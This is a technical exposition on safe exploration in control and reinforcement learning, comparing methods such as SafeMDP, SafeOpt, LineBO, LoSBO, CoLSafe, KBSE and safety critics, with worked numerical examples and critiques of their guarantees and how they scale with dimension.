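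Dividing by T gives the average shortfall, which falls to ε after about ε^−(2 + d/ν) measurements. With ν = 5/2, the value in the Mars experiment, and ε = 0.1, that is about 630 measurements in two dimensions, 25,000 in six and a million in ten, ignoring constant factors. Smoothness slows the growth considerably, but at 58 dimensions the estimate is still above 10²⁵. Mapping a whole safe region requires knowledge in more places than finding one maximum does, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer measurements.

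### Where the SafeMDP bound stops working

SafeMDP's guarantee holds after t measurements if t/(βγ) is at least C·N/ε², where N is the number of safely reachable states. The information gain γ is the most information that t measurements can give about the margin. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) defines it as the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/η²) over all choices of t measured states. Similar states make the rows of K similar and the determinant small, so a smooth kernel gives a small gain.

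The condition is hard to meet because β also contains γ. Since β is at least 300·γ·log³(t/δ), the left side t/(βγ) is at most t/(300·γ²·log³(t/δ)). The agent can meet the condition by collecting more data only if γ grows more slowly than the square root of t. Turchetta and colleagues note that the gain is sublinear in t for many common kernels, but that alone is not enough.

For a Matérn kernel, Vakili and colleagues prove that γ grows no faster than t^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Squaring this and dividing gives

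t/γ² ≈ t^((2ν − d)/(2ν + d)),

which grows only if d is less than 2ν. With ν = 5/2, the limit is five dimensions. In the table, M stands for the size that t/γ² has to reach.

| d | Gain γ | t/γ² | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t^(1/6) | t^(2/3) | M^1.5 |
| 2 | t^(2/7) | t^(3/7) | M^2.3 |
| 3 | t^(3/8) | t^(1/4) | M⁴ |
| 4 | t^(4/9) | t^(1/9) | M⁹ |
| 5 | t^(1/2) | constant | no finite number |
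| 6 | t^(6/11) | t^(−1/11) | no finite number |

The bound becomes too large to be useful well before it stops holding. If M is only 1,000, the bound is about 10⁷ measurements in two dimensions and 10²⁷ in four.

A sharper estimate of the gain cannot fix the argument, because Vakili and colleagues' upper bound already matches a known lower bound up to logarithms. The bound available when SafeMDP appeared in 2016 was weaker. It came from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) and had d(d+1) in place of d in the exponent. For the rover's two-dimensional map it gives t^(6/11), which grows faster than the square root of t, so it was too weak to prove that a finite number of measurements would be enough if the map were continuous.

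SafeMDP avoids this because its set of states is finite. With N states and a prior variance of 1, the matrix K has a rank of at most N, and the gain is at most (N/2)·log(1 + t/(η²N)). This bound grows only logarithmically in t, so the agent eventually meets the condition in any dimension. But the gain can be about as large as N, so if a fixed share of the states is safe, the required number of measurements grows roughly as N³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 values per axis, that is on the order of 10¹² measurements in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in four. Measuring every state separately, with enough repeats to average out the noise, would take a number of measurements roughly proportional to N, so the N³ growth is due more to a loose proof than to the difficulty of the task.

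The gain of the squared exponential kernel, the one with the length ℓ from the cart example, grows only as log^(d+1) t, so t/γ² eventually grows in every dimension. But with all constants set to 1, t permanently overtakes γ² only at about 24 million measurements in two dimensions and about 3 × 10²⁴ in six. The kernel also assumes that the margin is extremely smooth, which is a strong assumption for a robot that can hit a wall.

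Work on optimisation suggests that the limit at d = 2ν comes from the proof rather than from learning itself. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) studies an algorithm that always measures where the upper confidence bound is highest. The usual analysis bounds its regret by γ√T, which is too loose to be useful once d reaches 2ν. By increasing the regularisation, the term added to the diagonal of K, the paper obtains a bound of T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), whose exponent is below 1 in every dimension. Even under this bound, cutting the average regret tenfold for ν = 5/2 and d = 6 takes about 6 million times as many measurements. The result also does not carry over automatically to safe exploration, where the intervals have to keep the agent out of unsafe states as well.

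### A neural policy that still needs a grid

Proving that a policy is safe can still require a grid, even when a neural network replaces the table of actions. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) train a neural policy to bring a system to a goal, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The user supplies a rough model of the dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns the model's error.

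Their proof uses a Lyapunov function v(s), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step lowers v at every state where v is at most c, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the goal. A computer cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and demand a larger decrease there. Let u(s) be the upper confidence bound on v after the next step, and τ the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. Every grid point in the region must satisfy

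u(s) < v(s) − L′·τ, where L′ = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v.

L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. The decrease in v can differ by at most L′·τ between a state and its nearest grid point, so the extra decrease required at the grid points covers the states between them.

Suppose all three constants equal 1, so L′ = 3. If the policy lowers v by 0.03 at some grid point, τ must be below 0.01. Distance is the sum of the coordinate differences, so the centre of a cell with sides h is n·h/2 from the nearest grid point. To keep that distance below 0.01, h must shrink as the number of dimensions n grows. A unit cube needs about 100 points per axis in two dimensions, 200 in four and 300 in six, for totals of 10⁴, 1.6 × 10⁹ and 7 × 10¹⁴ points.

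Close to the goal, v is smaller than L′·τ, so no policy can lower it by that much. The user has to establish safety there in some other way. A finer grid shrinks this zone but has more points to check.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the grid check suffers from the curse of dimensionality, the common name for this exponential growth. They suggest an adaptive grid that is fine only where necessary. They add that the check need not run in real time, since the agent can keep using the last verified policy indefinitely. In their experiment on a simulated pendulum, with two state dimensions and one torque, the estimated safe region grew over 50 measurements and the pendulum never fell. However, a system this small cannot show whether the adaptive grid would be enough for a larger one.

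Their exploration theorem has the same weakness as SafeMDP's, because its condition also reduces to n/γ² for n measurements. The relevant dimension is larger here because the unknown model error depends on both the state and the action, so even the pendulum counts as three-dimensional.

### When dimension is harmless

Ten carts on ten separate tracks have 20 dimensions. A joint table with 100 values per axis would need 10⁴⁰ entries. But no cart affects another, and the joint margin is simply the smallest of the ten. Writing sᵢ, aᵢ and fᵢ for the state, action and dynamics of cart i, the maximum in the recursion splits up:

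max over a of minᵢ Vᵢ(fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)) = minᵢ max over aᵢ of Vᵢ(fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)).

Each cart can brake as well as possible without hindering the others, so the joint safety value is the smallest of the ten individual values. Ten two-dimensional tables, with 100,000 entries in total, can therefore replace the joint table. If the carts are identical, one table is enough. The agent also needs fewer measurements if it can measure each cart's margin separately. In the covering example, five measurements per position axis would cover one cart, so 50 would cover all ten.

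Separate tables can be wrong when two carts share a power supply that can drive or brake only one of them at a time. If both carts are at position 0.5 with velocity 0.9, each cart's own table gives a safety value of 0.095, which counts as safe. But their combined velocity is 1.8 and can fall by at most 1 per unit of time, so together they travel at least 1.8²/2 = 1.62 before it reaches zero. They have only 1.0 of track left in total, so at least one must run off the end. Determining safety correctly for this pair requires a four-dimensional table, and ten carts on one supply would require a 20-dimensional table.

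If the connection is weak, the user can treat it as a disturbance. Suppose a spring between two carts never accelerates either cart by more than 0.2. Each cart can keep its own two-dimensional table if that table assumes the worst pull at every moment. This is safe but cautious, because a cart at (0.5, 0.9) counts as lost, as it did under an outside push of the same size, even if the actual spring would have helped it brake.

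For larger systems, Bansal and colleagues describe an exact decomposition that works for some nonlinear systems even when the parts share states or controls. It has produced safe sets for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. For more tightly connected systems, they describe approximations that treat selected states as disturbances and can be made less cautious by using more computation.

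When the dynamics are linear, another way to avoid computing the value over a whole grid is to use the generalised Hopf formula, which turns calculating the value at a single chosen state into an optimisation problem.

Identical, independent agents can share a single computation. Weekly and Bayen simulated six quadcopters responding to wildfires and computed which could reach each point first in a changing wind. Since the aircraft had the same dynamics and the model ignored collisions between them, one two-dimensional calculation on a 200 × 200 grid replaced six. The shared calculation took 15 to 17 milliseconds instead of 69 to 77, and agreed with the separate calculations at 99.5% of the grid points.

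Collision avoidance couples the aircraft again, because the safe action for one depends on what the others do. Bansal and colleagues call the joint analysis of many vehicles intractable and instead describe a method that ranks them by priority. The highest-ranked vehicle plans its route first, and each later one treats those above it as moving obstacles. The computation then grows with the number of vehicles rather than exponentially with their combined dimensions, but a low-ranked vehicle may have to take a detour that a joint plan would avoid.

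## Keeping the kernel and dropping the grid

When a system does not split into small parts, a user can still keep a kernel model, provided the agent never has to list every state. Most methods that do this search over a few controller settings instead of states. Kernel-based safe exploration (KBSE), a 2026 method, still works with states but builds its safety function from a fixed number of samples.

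### Controller settings instead of states

SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm from which SafeMDP took its expanders, treats a whole trial as one measurement. The user fixes the form of a controller and leaves a few numbers open, such as its gains. The agent chooses a setting x for these numbers, runs the system once and records a noisy result. The setting is safe if the true result f(x) is at least a threshold h.

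Suppose a controller starts the cart at rest in the middle of the track, accelerates fully until position x, and then brakes fully. The cart takes as much distance to stop as it took to accelerate, so it stops at 2x, and the smallest margin in the trial is 1 − 2x. This margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in x, so a margin of 0.6 in one noiseless trial at x = 0.2 shows that every setting up to x = 0.5, the true limit, is safe.

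SafeOpt computes its intervals and extends its safe set as SafeMDP does, with settings in place of states. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt collects the expanders and also the maximisers, which are the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. It then runs the expander or maximiser with the widest interval. It needs no reach or return test because every trial starts afresh.

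Changing the search space can remove many dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 state dimensions, but Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, tune one by adjusting two or three numbers. But SafeOpt still needs a grid of settings, and Fiedler and colleagues call it impractical above about three dimensions.

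### Searching along one line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduced LineBO, an algorithm that replaces the grid with a series of lines. The agent draws a line through the best point so far, searches along it, moves to the best point it finds and draws another line. The safe version searches each line with SafeOpt. The number of points per line stays the same, say 100, whether the controller has two settings or 40. All the searches share one Gaussian process, so measurements from earlier lines inform later searches.

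The directions can be random, follow one setting at a time, or follow an estimate of the gradient. For random directions and no safety constraint, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the gap to the global optimum after K lines shrinks roughly as K^(−2/(d−1)), down to the accuracy of the line searches. Here d is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function changes. Cutting the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many lines if d = 5, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as many if d = 40. Dimension matters much less close to a well-behaved optimum. There, for the squared exponential kernel, the expected gap after T measurements is at most proportional to d^(3/2)·√(log T / T), so going from 4 settings to 40 raises the bound by a factor of 32.

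LineBO is therefore mainly for improving a controller that already works. It does not map the safe settings and can miss some that SafeOpt would find. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe region. If the search starts at the top of one arm and the best setting is at the top of the other, a straight line between them leaves the safe region. SafeOpt can work its way around the bend, but LineBO always searches along lines through the best setting found so far, so it stays in the first arm if performance is worse lower down.

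Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune SwissFEL, a free-electron laser in Switzerland that accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune such machines by hand. Experts selected between 5 and 40 settings to adjust, including magnet currents and beam positions. The machine fired 25 times per second, and the agent averaged ten pulses per measurement. Each method ran twice from the same deliberately detuned starting point. LineBO with estimated gradients reached a higher pulse energy than Nelder-Mead, a common local search method, and reached it sooner. The safe version kept to its constraint and exceeded the pulse energy of the previous expert setting within 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes.

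The evidence for 40 settings is a single successful run. The main constraint was a lower limit on the pulse energy, which is milder than the word "safety" suggests. Electron losses were a more serious concern, but the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons.

### When the kernel constants are wrong

SafeOpt's intervals extend β standard deviations to each side of the prediction. In the version that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, β is the kernel norm of f plus a term for the noise. The kernel norm, written ‖f‖, measures how much a function varies by the standards of the chosen kernel. If f is a sum of kernel functions with weights αᵢ centred at points xᵢ, then

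‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that rises and falls steeply within one length scale has a much larger norm. Some simple functions have no finite norm. Under the squared exponential kernel, every function with a finite norm is perfectly smooth, so the cart's margin 1 − |p| has no finite norm because it has a kink in the middle of the track. A margin defined as the distance to the nearest of several obstacles has similar kinks.

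A bound on the norm also limits how fast f can change, so the user does not have to supply a separate Lipschitz constant. For the squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·√(2 − 2k(x, x′)) ≤ ‖f‖·d(x, x′)/ℓ.

Baumann and colleagues note that SafeOpt can work from a norm bound alone. The Lipschitz constant derived from that bound is very conservative, because it must hold for the steepest function with that norm. Fiedler and colleagues test functions with a norm of 10 and a length scale of 0.14, which gives a constant ‖f‖/ℓ of about 71. A measured safety margin of 0.5 would then certify only points within 0.007 of the measurement. Deriving the constant from the norm bound also means that an error in the bound affects both the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz test.

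Few users could give a value for this norm. Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of characterising it and find none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into an upper bound. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt has used a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. To measure the effect, they ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, using 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. In the table, final performance is how far the best setting found got from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

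| Interval width | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Assumed norm of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Assumed norm of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Assumed norm of 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt is slow because its confidence intervals extend more than ten standard deviations to each side. The average failure rate across functions can also be low when one function fails in more than a quarter of its runs, and the user's one system could be that function.

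A wrong length scale causes the same kind of error. In the cart example from the first section, one exact measurement with ℓ = 0.2 cleared about 0.05 of track in each direction. With ℓ = 0.8 it would clear 0.2, although the agent has learned nothing more. When Fiedler and colleagues made the assumed length scale four times too long, they found violations in 12.6% of all runs and in 9.4% of runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but each is far above the 1% the method was supposed to allow. A length scale five times too short made the search perform worse.

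Norms and intervals that are too large show themselves early, because the agent stops finding anything new to try. Those that are too small are harder to notice, since the search appears to go well until a trial fails. A user can watch for this in several ways:

- **Compare each result with the interval computed before the trial.** If results fall outside it much more often than the model and the noise allow, the length scale is probably too long or the norm too small.
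- **Plot the model along a line.** Kirschner and colleagues gave the laser's operators such plots, with the predictions and the measurements together, so that they could see a poor fit and adjust the kernel.
- **Compute the smallest norm that fits the data.** Suppose two noiseless measurements 0.1 apart give 0 and 1. With ℓ = 0.2, every function through both points has a norm of at least 2.13, so an assumed norm of 2 is wrong. With ℓ = 0.1 the minimum is only 1.26, so the user has to judge the two constants together.

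These checks can show that a constant is wrong but cannot prove it right, because the function may change faster in places the agent has not tried. They also need data, and the first trials have to be safe before any data exists.

### Searching inside balls known to be safe

Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Their algorithm LoSBO requires only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at x, it adds every setting x′ for which

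y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

LoSBO applies the Lipschitz test from the first section to trials. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in the kernel can only slow the search. If L and E are valid, every trial is safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability. On the 100 test functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%.

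The settings that pass the test form a ball around x with radius (y − E − h)/L. In the cart example, with y = 0.6 at x = 0.2, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, the radius is 0.25. After t trials the safe set is a union of little more than t balls. A second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, searches these balls instead of a grid. It runs several gradient searches inside each ball for the setting with the highest upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), then tries the best one found. It drops the expanders and maximisers, since finding them requires a list of all settings.

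In one dimension, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two and six dimensions and on a bell-shaped function with ten, but in these tests they compared it only with random search. They obtained L by evaluating each function on a fine grid. A user with a real machine cannot do this and has to justify L from knowledge of the system.

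The balls do not solve the covering problem from the previous section. In ten dimensions, a hundred trials along a path can lead to a better controller, but they leave nearly all other settings unclassified.

### A cheaper estimator

Baumann and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe, keeps SafeOpt's search but replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The estimator predicts the value at a setting by averaging the measurements within a distance λ, and some kernels give nearer measurements more weight. It requires no matrix algebra, so the work per prediction grows at most in proportion to the number of measurements.

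The error bound combines Lλ, the most the function can change within the averaging distance, with a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate. With the values Baumann and colleagues use, L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, the interval extends at least 0.875 to each side, however many trials the agent runs. A smaller λ lowers this minimum but leaves fewer measurements to average.

On a simulated seven-joint arm with two controller settings, CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing within 60 trials. SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but was larger after 400 trials. On a standard laptop, choosing the settings for the 410th trial took about an hour with SafeOpt and 12.3 seconds with CoLSafe. On a real arm with three settings, CoLSafe improved performance faster than SafeOpt, without any failures.

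Baumann and colleagues attribute the difference in time to Gaussian processes, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. This can explain only part of the difference, because factorising a matrix for 410 measurements takes about 23 million operations, which a laptop completes in a fraction of a second. Most of the hour must have gone to other work, such as predicting values and testing expanders across the grid, or to inefficient code.

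CoLSafe still uses a grid, because it needs a finite list of settings. Its error bound depends on the number of settings D only through a logarithm, so a very long list would loosen the bound only slightly, but the program still has to go through the whole list. CoLSafe is therefore better suited to small computers and long experiments than to controllers with many settings.

### What a search over settings does not learn

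A setting that passes a trial may be unsafe under other conditions. With x = 0.4, the controller stops the cart at 0.8 when the cart starts from rest. If the cart starts in the middle of the track with a velocity of 0.7, it is moving faster when it begins to brake and stops at 1.045, beyond the end of the track. This starting state has a safety value of 0.755, so another controller could easily have kept the cart on the track.

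SafeOpt would not have learned this, because it stores one result per trial and discards the states along the way. An agent therefore cannot use it to decide which states to avoid or when to override an action. The user could add the starting state to the inputs, but for the seven-joint arm this would bring back at least 14 dimensions.

### KBSE: a safety function over states

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the states. Their method, KBSE, trains a neural policy for a system with unknown and partly random dynamics, and alongside it computes a barrier function B(s), which is low where the system starts and high where it fails. For a starting state s₀ and a horizon of T steps, the function must never be negative and must satisfy

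- B(s₀) ≤ η,
- B(s) ≥ ν at every unsafe state, with ν > η,
- E[B(s′)] − B(s) ≤ c at every state, where s′ is the next state under the policy and c is at least 0.

(These η and ν have nothing to do with the noise level and the Matérn parameter.) The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + cT)/ν.

Suppose each run ends when it first fails, or after T steps if it hasn't failed. Since B starts at no more than η and rises by at most c per step on average, its expected value at the end of a run is at most η + cT. B is at least ν in every failed run and never negative in the others, so the probability of failure is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 1,000, this bound is 0.15 when c is 0.0001. When c is 0.001, it is 1.05, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

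KBSE represents the barrier as a sum of kernel functions, B(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(s, sᵢ), over 500 or 2,000 states from the training data. It labels each state safe or unsafe and fits the weights αᵢ by regularised linear regression. The kernel matrix for 2,000 samples takes 32 megabytes at 8 bytes per number, whether a state has 2 dimensions or 376.

The third condition requires the average barrier value after an action, which depends on the unknown dynamics. KBSE estimates it with a conditional mean embedding, a kernel method that represents the distribution of next states by weights on recorded ones. The estimate is

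E[B(s′)] ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(s, a)·B(sᵢ′),

where sᵢ′ is the state that followed the i-th recorded transition. Transitions that began with a similar state and action generally get more weight. The formula for the weights is the same one that gives a Gaussian process its prediction, so the agent never needs an explicit model of the dynamics.

To correct an action, KBSE first fits a linear model, s′ ≈ Ps + Qa, to the last 500 transitions. It then looks for the action that satisfies B(Ps + Qa) ≤ ν and is closest to the policy's choice. The published algorithm corrects actions only when the current state is already unsafe, so it can shorten a violation but cannot prevent the first unsafe step. For a humanoid with 376 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions, fitting the model also means estimating 393 coefficients for each predicted coordinate from only 500 transitions.

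### Results on simulated robots

Majumdar and colleagues compare KBSE with four methods that penalise unsafe behaviour using an adjustable weight. The last column below shows the lower bound they report for the probability of a safe run with KBSE.

| Task | State and action dimensions | KBSE training time | Other methods | Violations in training | Training steps | Guaranteed safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
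| Pendulum | 3, 1 | 14 min | 7–12 min | 4,211 | 50,000 | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 2, 1 | 11 min | 7–11 min | 342 | 50,000 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4, 1 | 1.0 h | 0.8–0.9 h | 24 | 200,000 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11, 3 | 3.3 h | 2.6–2.9 h | 5,250 | 600,000 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17, 6 | 3.9 h | 2.6–3.0 h | 7,289 | 600,000 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27, 8 | 6.7 h | 2.6–2.9 h | 105,113 | 600,000 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376, 17 | 8.5 h | 4.4–5.0 h | 923 | 1,000,000 | 0.872 |

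The Ant, a four-legged robot, violated its constraint for more than a sixth of its training. It can run faster with its legs bent, which brings its body below the minimum height. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the long training time to the number of corrections, but the Humanoid also took nearly twice as long as with the other methods, and it had few violations. Single runs seem to vary a lot. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, a second experiment with the same constraint took 5.7 hours instead of 3.3 and had 3,745 violations instead of 5,250.

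In most tasks, violations became rarer as training went on. The Humanoid had 90% of its violations in the first 21% of training, and the Ant had 90% in the first 53%. For both the pendulum and the mountain car, 90% of violations occurred in the first 82% of training, close to the 90% that a constant rate would give.

In tests after training, KBSE had no violations on the five tasks from the inverted pendulum to the Humanoid. It also earned the highest reward on the Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Its advantage was clearest on the Walker and the Ant, where all four other methods had violations.

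The Humanoid's safety problem is easier than its 376 dimensions suggest. Its constraint depends only on the height of its centre of mass, which must stay above 1.05 metres. Majumdar and colleagues describe the pendulum's barrier as one-dimensional and the Hopper's as two-dimensional, with each covering only the constrained quantities. If they built the Humanoid's barrier the same way, the kernel sum also worked in one dimension.

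The labels also limit what the barrier can express. A state is labeled unsafe only if it violates the constraint now, so the fitted function approximates the boundary of the constraint, not the boundary of the maximal safe set. Majumdar and colleagues count it as a success that the pendulum's barrier reaches ν at the constraint's limit. For the cart, a barrier like this would give the lost state (0.5, 1.1) the same low value as a cart at rest in the same position. The dynamics enter only through c, so c has to account for every state that is still within the limits but about to fail.

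### Testing the KBSE guarantee

Theorem 2 of the paper by Majumdar and colleagues says how large c must be. Let F(s, a) be the estimated change in the barrier plus an allowance for error:

F(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s, a)·B(sᵢ′) − B(s) + ε·B̄.

Here ε limits the error of the embedding and B̄ is an upper bound on the barrier's kernel norm. (For the kernel that KBSE uses, a further factor in the allowance equals 1.) The theorem requires that at every state some action satisfies F(s, a) ≤ c. The smallest valid constant is therefore

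c = max over s of min over a of F(s, a).

Equation 13, which is supposed to compute the constant, takes the minimum over states and the maximum over actions, the reverse of what the theorem requires. The results can differ a great deal. Suppose F is −0.3 and −0.2 for the two actions in a state near the centre, and 0.05 and 0.10 in a state near the limit. The theorem requires c = 0.05, but the printed equation gives −0.2, which becomes 0 because c cannot be negative. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and T = 10, the valid limit on the probability of failure is 0.55, but the printed equation gives 0.05. In other cases the equation can make the constant too large, but it does not establish the condition the theorem needs.

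The equation may be a misprint, but then the allowance for error causes a different problem. In a state far from all the recorded ones, every kernel value is close to 0, so the predicted barrier value and B(s) are also close to 0, and F(s, a) is about ε·B̄ for every action. B̄ is at least ν because the norm of B is at least as large as any of its values. Therefore c must be at least about ε·ν, and the limit on the probability of failure is at least ε·T. With 2,000 samples, Majumdar and colleagues' formula gives ε = 0.093, so the limit over 1,000 steps is at least 93, far above the maximum possible probability of 1. If the state space includes such remote states, for example ones with extreme velocities, the theorem in this form cannot give the 0.872 reported for the Humanoid.

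ε shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of samples. To bring ε·T below 1 at the stated confidence of 99.999%, KBSE would need about 34 million samples, and their kernel matrix would occupy 9,000 terabytes. The published value of ε is also too small for that confidence. The formula uses a natural logarithm, so the factor 1 + √10 in the appendix corresponds to 99.3%.

The formula probably does not apply here. Majumdar and colleagues take it from the standard error bound for repeated draws from one distribution, but each transition here starts from a different state and action, so the data rarely include repeated draws from the same distribution. The bound also does not depend on the dimension, although estimating the dynamics everywhere generally takes more data in higher dimensions.

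KBSE has an advantage over SafeOpt in finding the norm, because it constructs B itself and can calculate ‖B‖ exactly from the weights. The appendix instead refits B with a different kernel and with regularisation, which tends to shrink the norm, so the resulting value may not be an upper bound. KBSE also still assumes that the unknown dynamics are regular enough for its kernel, and a user who picks the wrong length scale faces the same risk as with SafeOpt. Comparing predicted with actual barrier values on new transitions would reveal a poor fit, though only in the regions the agent visits.

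Even a valid c would not automatically certify the trained policy. Theorem 2 concerns whether a suitable action exists, but the policy may choose another one, and KBSE does not intervene before the state is unsafe. To certify the policy, the user would have to find the maximum of F(s, π(s)) over all states, where π(s) is the policy's action in state s. For the Humanoid, this means searching 376 dimensions, and checking only sampled states could miss the worst one.

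The reported probabilities are therefore not established guarantees. The test runs are better evidence, but there are few of them. All the average costs and episode lengths are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five test episodes per task. Even if none of five runs has a violation, the failure probability could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. On the mountain car, KBSE averaged 18.2 violations in episodes of about 150 steps. If its guaranteed safety probability of 0.572 held, at most 43% of runs would contain any violation, so those runs would have to average at least 42 violations each to produce that overall average.

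## Training a neural safety value from experience

A safety critic is a neural network, trained on transitions the agent records, whose output Q(s, a) estimates the safety value of taking action a in state s. Unlike KBSE's barrier, it learns to identify states that are still within the limits but from which the agent can no longer avoid violating them.

### One training step

Training repeats four operations:

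1. The agent takes an action and stores s, a, g(s) and the next state s′ in a replay buffer, a large memory of past transitions.
2. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and uses the safety recursion to compute a target for each transition, y = min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.
3. It takes a gradient step, which changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. The agent collects more transitions, and the next batch gets its targets from the updated critic.

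Suppose a transition starts at a margin of 0.3 and the critic's best value at the next state is −0.05, so the target is −0.05. If the critic currently predicts 0.2 for this state and action, the gradient step lowers the prediction a little. It also changes the predictions for similar states, because they share parameters. The update therefore propagates by similarity, but no Lipschitz constant or kernel limits how far it spreads.

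When actions are continuous, the program cannot try every a′, so Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the backup actor, to output the action with the highest predicted safety value. They keep the targets steadier by computing them with a slower-changing copy of the critic.

Some critics estimate the safety value of one policy instead of the best achievable value, so their targets use the action that this policy would take in s′. For the cart at (0.5, 0.9), the best achievable value is 0.095, but a policy that accelerates for 0.1 time units before braking has a value of −0.095. A negative value from such a critic means that this policy will fail, but another policy may still avoid failure.

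### Memory shrinks, but coverage does not

A critic for a humanoid with 58 state dimensions and 29 action dimensions has 87 inputs. With two layers of 256 units, it has about 89,000 parameters, which take up 0.35 megabytes. A table with 100 values per axis would need 10¹⁷⁴ entries. The same network for the cart has about 67,000 parameters, so going from three inputs to 87 increases memory and computation per update by only about a third.

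The number of transitions needed to cover the state space does not shrink in the same way, because the earlier covering argument for measurements also applies to a critic. In practice the agent needs good predictions only in the states it might enter. Those may be a tiny part of the space, but they change as the policy improves.

### The discount and the failures it hides

As the first section explained, the update behind step 2 is not a contraction. For example, if all margins lie between −1 and 1, the update leaves a guess of −2 everywhere and a guess of −3 everywhere unchanged, so the two guesses stay 1 apart.

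The discount factor γ that Fisac and colleagues introduced, a number just below 1, makes the update contract:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Discounting by γ treats each step as if the episode had probability 1 − γ of ending there. One update now shrinks the gap between the two guesses from 1 to γ, and repeated updates make every initial guess converge to the same answer.

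However, the answer is no longer the true safety value. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it is −0.1. The true safety value is −0.1 all along. The discounted value one step before the failure is (1 − γ) − 0.1γ = 1 − 1.1γ, and k steps before it the value is

V = 1 − 1.1·γᵏ.

With γ = 0.99, this value is −0.005 nine steps before the failure and +0.005 ten steps before it. Even a critic that fits the discounted recursion perfectly therefore labels the state safe when the failure is ten or more steps away. The table gives the distance at which such a critic stops detecting this failure and a shallower one, and the number of updates needed to halve an error in the initial guess.

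| γ | Failure of −0.1 hidden from | Failure of −0.01 hidden from | Updates to halve an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 1 step | 69 |
| 0.999 | 96 steps | 10 steps | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 954 steps | 100 steps | 6,932 |

Zhang and colleagues' humanoid receives 50 commands per second, so nine steps last less than a fifth of a second. A γ closer to 1 gives an earlier warning but slows learning. A common compromise is to start with a lower γ and raise it during training.

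The example is an extreme case because the margin doesn't indicate danger until the end. The cart's margin, by contrast, shrinks steadily as it approaches the end of the track. At (0.5, 1.1), with steps of 0.1 time units, γ = 0.99 gives a value of −0.080, close to the true −0.105. With γ = 0.9 the value is +0.097, so the state appears safe even though the cart can no longer avoid failure.

Discounting can make the safety value higher than the true value but never lower. The discounted value is an average of the smallest margins over episodes of different lengths, and an episode that stops early may miss the worst moment. The user can compensate by accepting only values above some positive threshold, but this also rejects safe states with small margins.

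### Targets that look further ahead

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-step target with the smallest of the next n recorded margins, where n is drawn at random with a mean of 1/(1 − λ). With probability δⁿ, the target also includes the critic's estimate for the state after those n steps. The paper uses λ = δ = 0.99, so the target covers 100 steps on average.

In the example with the −0.1 failure, the value k steps before the failure becomes 1 − 1.1·0.99ᵏ·(1 + 0.01k). This value is negative, correctly marking the state as unsafe, up to 49 steps before the failure instead of nine. An initial error also halves with every update instead of every 69 updates.

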